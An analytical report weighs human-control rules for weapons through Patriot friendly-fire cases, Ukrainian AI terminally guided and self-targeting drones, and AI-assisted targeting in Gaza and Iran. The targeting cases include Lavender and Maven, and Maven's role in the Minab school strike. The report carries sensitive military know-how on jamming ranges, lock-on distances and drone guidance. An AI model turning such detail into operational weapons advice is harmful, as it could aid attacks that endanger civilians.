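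A hypothetical ship's gun detects a missile at 5 km and has to destroy it by 500 metres. The crew has 15 seconds against a missile at 300 metres per second and 5 seconds against one at 900, before subtracting any processing time. A five-second approval would therefore leave no time to stop the faster missile. But a crew that switches the gun to automatic only during a raid, with no friendly aircraft nearby, may well exercise more control than one that leaves it on automatic all week. To compare ships' crews with Patriot crews, an assessor would need to know how long each crew leaves the automatic mode on, for which kinds of target, and what else is flying nearby while it is on.

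### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot did well against missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Crews engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably successfully, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Ding, a Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting nobody.

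Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that 2 of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, so the crews shot down roughly one in 20,000 of them. The 18% is more relevant to an approval rule because such a rule takes effect only when a crew is about to fire.

A rare fault could produce so many errors because there were so many flights. Suppose, for illustration, that a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four friendly flights as missiles, alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of its alarms would be false, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

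A Patriot missile hit the Tornado on the night of 22 March as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery. The inquiry found the computer's criteria too broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.

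The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could not send a second kind of query because nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about what else was in the air. They had about one minute to decide. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the battery's crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

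Hawley gives a much shorter time for this decision, less than ten seconds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation repeats that figure. But Hawley mentions it only in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles, and the computer had not classified the Tornado as one. The British inquiry's figure of one minute seems more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The two figures may, however, measure different intervals.

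After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before the system could fire. On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There was no missile, and Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, but in Hawley's account wanted only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, readying the launchers amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's seeker was looking for a ballistic missile but picked up the F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

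The American investigation, as NBC News quotes it, found that the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor. That reads as though the staff meant to fire, and whether they did affects what a different rule would have changed.

There were other false tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the system displayed missiles that did not exist and marked friendly aircraft as missiles.

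### Whether more time would have helped

The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited longer to fire. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The proposed five-second minimum would have made no difference, because the crew already had about a minute. A habit of using the whole minute might have saved the aircraft, but the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

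The crews had also had little practice in questioning the computer. Hawley found that earlier tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but that the training never covered these faults. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

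In the F/A-18 case, the system's default action when no one answered mattered more than the time allowed for an answer. If the batteries had held fire until they received a separate approval, then on Hawley's account of the director's intentions, the order would only have readied the launchers. But if the director meant to fire, five more seconds would hardly have raised doubts, since two batteries had reported an incoming missile.

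The Army board thought the director had enough information after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. Still, the interceptor's flight gives the crew a few more seconds to reconsider without delaying the shot, and an assessment should count those seconds.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had minutes to identify an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz. They mistook the Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The investigation and the hearings that followed mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding puts more weight on the design of the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft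 was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during combat by comparing successive altitude readings. A systems engineer at the manufacturer had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but was unsuccessful.

In 2003 the crews accepted a machine's mistake, but people on the Vincennes misread correct information from their system. A human decision step can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Time seems to help when crews can use it to check further, for example by trying a second code, asking headquarters or reading the rate of climb off the screen. Three cases can't establish this firmly, especially as they are known because they ended badly. An inquiry is much less likely when a crew waits and lets a friendly aircraft pass.

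### Saturation attacks and rubber stamps

Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, requires a high level of automation because operators who intervene too closely could be overwhelmed. A single missile that gets through can do great harm. Ding describes how Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud in 1991, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error in the software, but a slow approval that let the missile through would have had the same result.

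The two aircraft shot down in 2003 carried three people in total. At that average, an approval rule that let through one missile as deadly as the Dhahran Scud would have to prevent about nineteen shootdowns to save as many lives as the missile took. But few missiles that get through would hit a full barracks, and preventing a second Vincennes shootdown would save more lives than ten missiles like the Dhahran Scud would take. So the number of lives the rule saves or loses depends heavily on what is flying nearby and where the missiles would land.

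The US military imposed a much stricter rule in 2003. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get that authorisation when a ballistic missile is incoming, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units fired nothing more during that campaign. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so we can't tell from this episode how many would have got through. It is also weak evidence that the restriction prevented any shootdowns of friendly aircraft, since crews had shot down only two in the weeks before it.

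An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, raises the opposite objection, that a short approval by a reviewer who can't verify the machine's reasoning adds delay without adding safety. It accepts that a quick look can catch obvious errors. But where real review is impossible, it says the military should either slow or narrow the system until it can be reviewed, or admit that the machine decides and design the safeguards accordingly. Americans for Responsible Innovation largely shares this diagnosis but still wants the five seconds, as a first condition on which the others depend. Experiments on automation bias can help show how often a brief look catches a mistake.

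Which objection is better depends on the situation. In a raid of six fast missiles with no other aircraft around, requiring one operator's approval loses four interceptions and prevents no mistaken attacks on aircraft. If alarms come one at a time amid heavy friendly traffic, the same requirement may lose no interceptions, and is worth having even if it catches only one mistake in ten. The Defense Science Board likewise thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol was right for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and it recommended more operator control.

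A crew could switch between modes as conditions change, but the board expected future wars to bring missile attacks and air battles at the same time. Crews would then most need automatic firing when friendly aircraft were most exposed to it. The board also recommended keeping those aircraft in agreed return corridors, which would help without using the crew's time.

### Where the time budget misleads

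The model assumes that every object on the screen is a missile and that every decision takes five seconds. The first assumption is wrong when there are false alarms. A single operator has ten seconds to respond to the fast missiles, so assessing one false track leaves time to approve firing at only one real missile, and assessing two leaves no time for any.

The estimate of five seconds per target also assumes that the operator is alert and ready. The general who asked for the crew studies described air defence as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley reports that people are very poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and that they are slower to resume a task that a machine has been doing. If a tired operator needs eight seconds per target, they can approve only one of the fast missiles as a target instead of two. They still have time to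 approve all six of the slow ones, but with two seconds to spare instead of twenty.

Civilian air traffic lengthens the decision further. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the operators' role in three shootdowns of airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. An operator who has to rule out an airliner may need to compare the track with a flight schedule or try to reach the pilot by radio, and could hardly do either in five seconds. A realistic time budget would allow longer for each decision near busy air routes, which reduces the number of missiles the crew can approve.

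Adding operators is also harder than it looks in the table. After 2003 the Army concluded that two people in a van could no longer run Patriot engagements on their own, and it tried out a larger coordination centre and new software. Hawley, who had warned beforehand that the test unit's training was falling short, reported that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent in the trials. A useful trial would measure how long trained crews take to decide late in a quiet shift, with false tracks and airliners mixed in among the missiles.

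## Ukraine's drones with automatic terminal guidance

Unlike an air-defence crew, which often has too little time to decide whether to fire, the pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually has enough time but may lose the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. The pilot can then no longer call off the attack. Ukrainian companies have therefore built terminal guidance, onboard software that flies the last part of the approach by itself. A human-control rule could have almost no effect on this technology if it only requires a person to choose the target, but could remove most of its benefit if it requires a person to stay in control until impact.

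*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claims the figure is 95%.

### From selection to impact

Most of the small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap quadcopters that carry explosives and that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar's earlier study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), describes an attack with VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. The pilot enters a code to unlock the targeting function and flies towards the target area, watching the video and a reading of the link's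 quality. If jamming disrupts the link, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After finding and confirming a target, the pilot switches on the lock, and the software steers the drone into the chosen point. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, for instance towards thinner armour, but the drone continues its attack if the link fails.

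A reporter watched a test of a similar system for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The pilot picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The unarmed drone flew to the car. Its maker, The Fourth Law, says the software takes over for the last 500 metres. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* gives a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for such systems. The maker of another system, ZIR, told CSIS that its drones lock on from 1 km and can operate by themselves up to 3 km away.

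Terminal guidance helps because jamming is often strongest near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from farther away can fly through the jamming without its pilot's control. Hills and buildings also cut the link to low-flying drones, and so do Ukraine's own jammers. Even a working link can delay the signal by two or three seconds, which makes it hard for a pilot to steer the drone into a moving vehicle.

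### Where the 70–80% comes from

The best-known estimate of the benefit, from Bondar's 2025 study, is that guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the success rate, so a force needs about 6.7 drones per hit at 15% and about 1.3 at 75%. Bondar gives similar numbers: one or two drones per target with guidance and eight or nine without it.

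The study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. It supports the estimate by reporting that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. It doesn't give a number of flights. Some of the companies sell the equipment, and people who have all heard the same figure may agree on it without having measured anything.

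Other reports add little independent evidence. Breaking Defense took its figures from Bondar. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, cited preliminary results from one brigade whose success rate rose from 20% to 80% with his products. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim from another outlet that AI targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. Going from 20% to 80% is also a fourfold increase, so the two claims could have the same source. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

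Pilot skill could account for part of the improvement. In Bondar's interviews, frontline operators put the success rate at 10–15% for most missions with cheap FPV drones and at 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. If the best crews received the new modules first, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the software's effect. Raising the hit rate to 75% saves about 5.3 drones per hit for a pilot who starts at 15%, but only about 1.2 for one who starts at 40%.

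VGI-9 works best against large objects such as tanks and artillery, but it can't reliably hit a particular weak spot. One unit may count any hit on a tank as a success, while another counts only hits that disable it.

It is also unclear whether the percentage covers all launches or only flights that reach a lock-on. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and loses 40 to faults, weather or jamming before their pilots find a target. If the other 60 lock on and 54 of them hit, the success rate is 90% per lock-on but 54% per launch. A rate of 75% per launch would require at least 75 of the 100 drones to lock on. Bondar's low baseline seems to refer to whole missions, so comparing it with a guided figure that covered only lock-ons would exaggerate the improvement.

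Published combat records don't settle this because they include hits but not launches. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports an official total of 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, puts Ukraine's FPV drone production that year at nearly three million. Dividing the strikes by this figure gives an unreliable success rate of about 27%, because the strikes include those by bomber drones, which can attack many times, and nobody knows how many of the FPV drones were still in storage. A drone that loses its link and crashes leaves no strike video. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) notes that FPV drones are uniquely suited to producing such videos, which draws attention to the drones and makes them useful as propaganda.

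The few published launch counts are small. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten trial launches of one module all hit their targets. When Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone brigade, used the module in combat, about half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. If the true success rate were 75%, ten or fewer of 20 strikes would succeed only about 1 time in 70. The crews were new to the module, so their rate may have improved later, but good results in trials evidently don't guarantee similar results in combat.

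### The sceptics and the newer tests

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) was much more cautious. It reported that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said that it had trouble following moving targets, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that crews struggled to get quadcopters within range. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet attack drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve into a pile of debris at the last moment.

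Part of that assessment is now out of date. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in no more than three attempts.

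A module with a 50% hit rate has a 50% chance of passing this test, and a 75% hit rate raises that chance to about 84%. If all seven modules had a 50% hit rate, six or more would pass in about 6% of such trials. The result suggests that most of them hit more than half the time under these conditions. The published scenario mentions no jamming and includes no pilots flying by hand for comparison, so the test can't show how much guidance improves on a human pilot.

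The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. That could happen without any change in the success rate if units launched ten times as many guided drones. The increase does indicate that the technology has spread, and *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025. The institute's doubts about scale therefore no longer hold, but its doubts about reliability have been only partly answered. Guidance very probably gives an average pilot a large advantage against vehicles, but a success rate of 75% of all launches in ordinary combat remains unproven.

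### Three rules for the same drone

Suppose first that the rule requires a person to select the target before the software locks on. Pilots already do this, so a force would keep the whole improvement that Bondar describes, whatever its true size. Her figures compare two ways of flying to a target that a person has picked. They can't tell us what a force would gain by removing the person from the choice of target, although people sometimes cite them as evidence for autonomous weapons in general. (A drone that can strike only what its pilot picked probably falls outside the definition negotiated in Geneva anyway.)

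A stricter rule would require that a person be able to abort the attack until impact. A manufacturer could comply by programming the drone to break off the attack whenever it loses the link. In the table, the assumed hit rate for a guided drone is 75% if it continues and zero if it breaks off.

| Attacks in which the link fails after lock-on | Hits per 100 drones under the abort rule | Drones per hit |
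|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 60 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 45 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 30 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 15 | 6.7 |

If the link fails in 80% of attacks, the abort rule eliminates the entire improvement over manual flying's 15% success rate. Near a target with its own jammer, the link may fail almost every time. The rule would therefore reduce success most against equipment that the enemy considers worth a jammer, which is probably also less likely than other targets to be civilian. It would reduce success little against unprotected vans and cars, where it could prevent more mistakes.

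The force could also adapt by switching to fibre-optic drones. These unroll a thin cable behind them, so jammers can't cut the link and the pilot can see the target until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. At a public CSIS event, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar called the cable a much simpler solution to jamming than AI. Manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 km, though the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry. A Ukrainian industry figure told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting. That judgement may predate the newer modules, but it means that an assessor shouldn't assume that a force under an abort rule would go back to manual radio control and a 15% success rate. It would be fairer to compare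 guided drones with fibre-optic ones, which requires a success rate for fibre-optic drones.

The third possibility is not to require a human to select targets. This might reduce the staff time needed for each hit more than the number of drones. *Defining Autonomy* puts the team behind a typical FPV strike at three to six people. If a team of four spends half an hour on each launch, a hit takes about 13 person-hours at a 15% success rate and 2.7 at 75%. If the same team could release ten drones at once to find their own targets, and the drones still hit 75% of the time and picked the right objects, a hit would take about 0.3 person-hours.

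Azhnyuk hopes for gains on this scale, and spoke to the Kyiv Independent about multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". He also told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let AI make decisions and Ukraine refused to, because machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days. This argument is stronger for a long-range search than for the attacks his company's current drones make, in which the pilot is already looking at the target and selects it with a switch.

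### What can change after lock-on

If the operator cannot abort the attack after lock-on, nobody can respond to what happens before impact. At 25 metres per second, a drone takes 40 seconds to reach a target from 1,000 metres, 20 seconds from 500 metres and 4 seconds from 100 metres. In 40 seconds, a soldier could surrender, a civilian could walk more than 50 metres and reach a parked truck, or the truck could drive more than 500 metres at 50 km/h and enter a village. In 4 seconds, a person can walk less than 6 metres.

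The pilot often loses the link for only part of the approach. If a jammer covers the last 250 metres before the target, the pilot of a drone that locked on at 1,000 metres keeps the link for the first 30 seconds and loses it for the last 10. Even with a link, signal delay makes an abort less useful in those final seconds. If the picture reaches the pilot two or three seconds late, an abort rule is of almost no use when the drone locks on at 100 metres, but it can matter a great deal at 1,000 metres, and more as lock-on distances grow.

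A pilot who can abort an attack can also stop it when the software makes an error. With a working link, a pilot might have noticed the Lancet turning towards the debris. If a bus had been there instead, stopping the drone would have saved lives.

How often the abort rule would prevent a mistaken attack is unknown, but a simple calculation shows what an assessor would need to find out. Suppose the link fails in 4,000 of 10,000 guided attacks. Suppose also that in one of every 200 attacks without a link, something changes that should stop the attack, and that a pilot who could see the change would react in time in half of those cases. The abort rule would then prevent 10 mistaken attacks and give up 3,000 hits. If such a change occurred in one of every 20 attacks without a link, as it might in a busy town, the rule would prevent 100 mistaken attacks for the same number of lost hits.

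Fibre-optic drones could provide the missing data, because their video continues until impact. Reviewers could mark the point 1,000 metres from the target in each recording, look for civilians, surrenders or misidentified objects that appear after it, and note whether the pilot aborted the attack. They would have to include aborted flights, which units have little reason to publish. They would also need many recordings, because even if 300 showed none of these events, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The results would apply to radio-controlled drones only if both kinds attack similar targets in similar places.

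The ability to abort protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. The Institute for the Study of War observes that FPV pilots should in theory be able to take greater care because they see what they are about to hit. Yet Russian FPV drones have struck clearly civilian targets in southern Ukraine so often that people call it a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. In such a campaign, an abort rule would not protect civilians unless someone also enforced the law of war.

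### Drones that find their own targets

Russia's V2U is the best-known drone said to choose its own targets. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande call it fully autonomous, but they also write that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest. They later state that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They give no figures for how often the V2U finds a target, hits it or chooses the wrong one.

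The Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone in June 2025, without naming it. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed a group of six with differently coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise one another. Each reportedly carried a 3 kg warhead, a high-resolution camera and a small computer to process video, and had a range of up to 80 km. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. The drone could reportedly detect, classify and select targets without needing an operator to authorise the strike.

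Wreckage can confirm that a drone carried a camera, computer and warhead, which makes it plausible that the drone could recognise targets. It doesn't show whether a person had picked the target in a particular attack. To establish that, an investigator would need the drone's software or mission log, or many strikes on targets that no operator could have known about at launch. The V2U's existence and general design therefore seem fairly well documented, but its independence in combat seems much less so.

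Ukraine may be moving in the same direction. Experts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) say its Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves after a crew launches them towards an area. One of the experts, Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, said that Ukraine can send hundreds of the drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them. Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides on the use of such weapons. Both accounts could be true if the decision is to launch the drones at a stretch of road, or if an operator confirms each target over a long-range link. The public descriptions leave both possibilities open, and a selection rule would regulate the difference between them.

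Choosing a target is also harder for software than following one. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that current systems can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200 km flight could make a drone dangerous to friendly forces or civilians. Vans and lorries on a supply road are hard to classify because soldiers and civilians both drive them. Hit rates don't measure these mistakes, because a drone that strikes the wrong van has still hit the target it chose.

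### A fairer comparison

A field comparison could separate the effects of guidance, the abort and human selection. One unit would fly one model of drone with the same guidance module in every aircraft, so that weight and cameras don't differ. Each time a pilot selects a target, the module would choose at random among three modes:

- The pilot flies the drone by hand until impact.
- The software flies it and continues if the link fails.
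- The software flies it but breaks off if the link fails.

Comparing the first two modes shows the effect of guidance, and comparing the last two shows the effect of guaranteeing an abort. Random assignment matters because, as RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports, soldiers decide on each mission whether to use guidance. Ordinary combat records will understate its effect if soldiers save it for heavily jammed targets, and overstate it if they use it mostly on easy ones.

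The unit would log every launch, including those that never reach a target, with the pilot, the target type, the lock-on distance, the link's strength and when the link failed. Someone who doesn't know which mode was used would judge the result from a second drone's video. About a dozen attacks in each mode would be enough to detect a difference as large as that between success rates of 15% and 75%. Telling 75% from 60% would take about 150 per mode. Reliably detecting a drop in mistaken attacks from 1% to 0.5% would take nearly 5,000 per mode.

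Commanders are unlikely to choose at random how to attack a tank that is firing at their soldiers, so much of the work should be done on a test range. LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026) describes a defence ministry test in which FPV drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and struck targets under several types of jamming. Such a test would need only modest changes to include the three modes. In some runs, the testers could also send a bus or a tractor into the scene after lock-on, without telling the pilots which runs.

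To test human selection, testers could mix decoys and civilian vehicles with military ones and let either the pilot or the software choose the target, using the same camera and time limit. The testers would know for certain what each vehicle was, so they could count the wrong vehicles struck and the right ones passed over.

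## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

In the Ukrainian attacks, a pilot picks the target and software flies the drone to it. Israeli forces in Gaza and American forces in Iran have used software at an earlier stage, to propose targets that people then approve. A person is formally present in every such attack, so a rule that demanded human approval would change nothing on paper. Its real effect would depend on how long that person looks, what they can see and how often they say no. Armed forces publish almost none of this, and most of the public evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. (The Geneva definition probably doesn't reach software that only recommends targets.)

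### From sensor data to approval

Suppose a satellite photographs a warehouse where lorries come and go at night. An analyst compares the pictures with intercepted calls, concludes that the building holds missiles, and nominates it by adding it to a list of possible targets, with its coordinates and the reasons for the nomination. Other staff verify the nomination by checking that the evidence is recent and concerns the right building. Specialists then make a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts how many civilians a given weapon would harm at a given hour. They may suggest a smaller bomb or a different time. A lawyer advises on whether the attack is lawful, and a commander approves or refuses it.

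American forces now use the Maven Smart System after intelligence comes in and before the later reviews, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The system, made by Palantir Technologies, combines more than 150 data inputs. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which also says that Maven uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Anthropic's chief executive has said that he doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

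If these descriptions are right, software speeds up target nomination most, and also helps with ranking targets, choosing weapons and preparing the legal paperwork. It is much less clear that it speeds up verification, which may require someone to find new evidence. A backlog forms when nomination speeds up and verification doesn't. If a staff used to nominate 20 targets a day and now nominates 200, and each still takes 30 minutes to verify, verification takes 100 person-hours a day instead of 10.

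Software can also change a step that people still carry out. A lawyer who writes advice from scratch has to look for the facts, while one who receives a finished justification starts from the case for striking. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that a person can keep the authority to decide while the system's ranking and framing of information narrow their judgement. They expect a fast tempo to turn decision-makers into supervisors. The essay offers no measurements, but it explains why assessors need to examine more than who signed off.

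### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom the magazine identifies only by initials. They said that the army depended almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. Officers had general approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why the system had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence.

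The well-known claim that approval took about 20 seconds rests on thin evidence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source calls the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and reports personally spending 20 seconds on each target to make sure that it was male. Common Dreams quotes an officer called B., who may be the same source, as saying that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". Both are personal accounts of the early part of the war, not logged times. Some officers may have taken longer, and the 20 seconds may not include checks by others on the house or the weapon.

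The Israeli military rejects this account. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirms that intelligence officers use AI but says that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. That is compatible with 20-second reviews, because an officer who approves a bombing after looking at a name for 20 seconds has still made the decision. The dispute is over whether the reviews had any substance, and only records of them could resolve it.

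The investigation also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700. A check on whether the target is male would catch hardly any of these errors, because a man whom Lavender has mistaken for a fighter would pass it even if the officer spent 20 minutes on it. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, which summarises the investigation, says Lavender was meant to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. The remaining check was fast because officers had so little to verify. A rule that set only a minimum review time would not change what they had to verify.

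### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

Officials who speak on the record say that people control the process. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

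Anonymous sources involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Other anonymous sources said that the Pentagon had cut its teams for limiting civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

The campaign shows that American forces can now strike very many targets in a day, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone examined them. Nobody seems to have published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent on each. The review time can't be calculated by dividing 24 hours by the 1,000 targets struck, which gives 86 seconds each, because staff had prepared many of the targets before that day, several reviewers can work at once, and the number of rejected nominations is unknown.

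### The Minab school strike

One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a larger toll to the same media, 168 children and 14 teachers, which is hard to reconcile with Airwars' list. Reporters have had almost no access to the town.

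Several investigations hold the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached this conclusion and found that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had committed a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the naval base next door. The American government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," and the government rejects the mission's report.

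The origin of the mistake is fairly well documented. The school had once been part of the base, but satellite pictures show walls and separate entrances dividing the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The main American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. But Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true if a new report about a commander drew attention to the old database entry.

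The link to AI is weaker. Someone entered the school into Maven with its wrong label, and Maven included it among the targets it recommended for the first day. Nobody has shown that the software chose the school without human involvement, or that people would have spared it without the software. Military Times cites Pentagon data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, but poor image recognition probably didn't cause this error, because the wrong label was already in the database.

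In Bloomberg's report, officials on the inquiry say that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. The software was perhaps never built to do that. However, The New Arab relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". Better software might fix the failure that Bloomberg describes, but the one that CNN describes calls for a rule on who may override a warning and what they must record when they do. The sources may be describing different programs, and the unpublished inquiry could presumably settle this.

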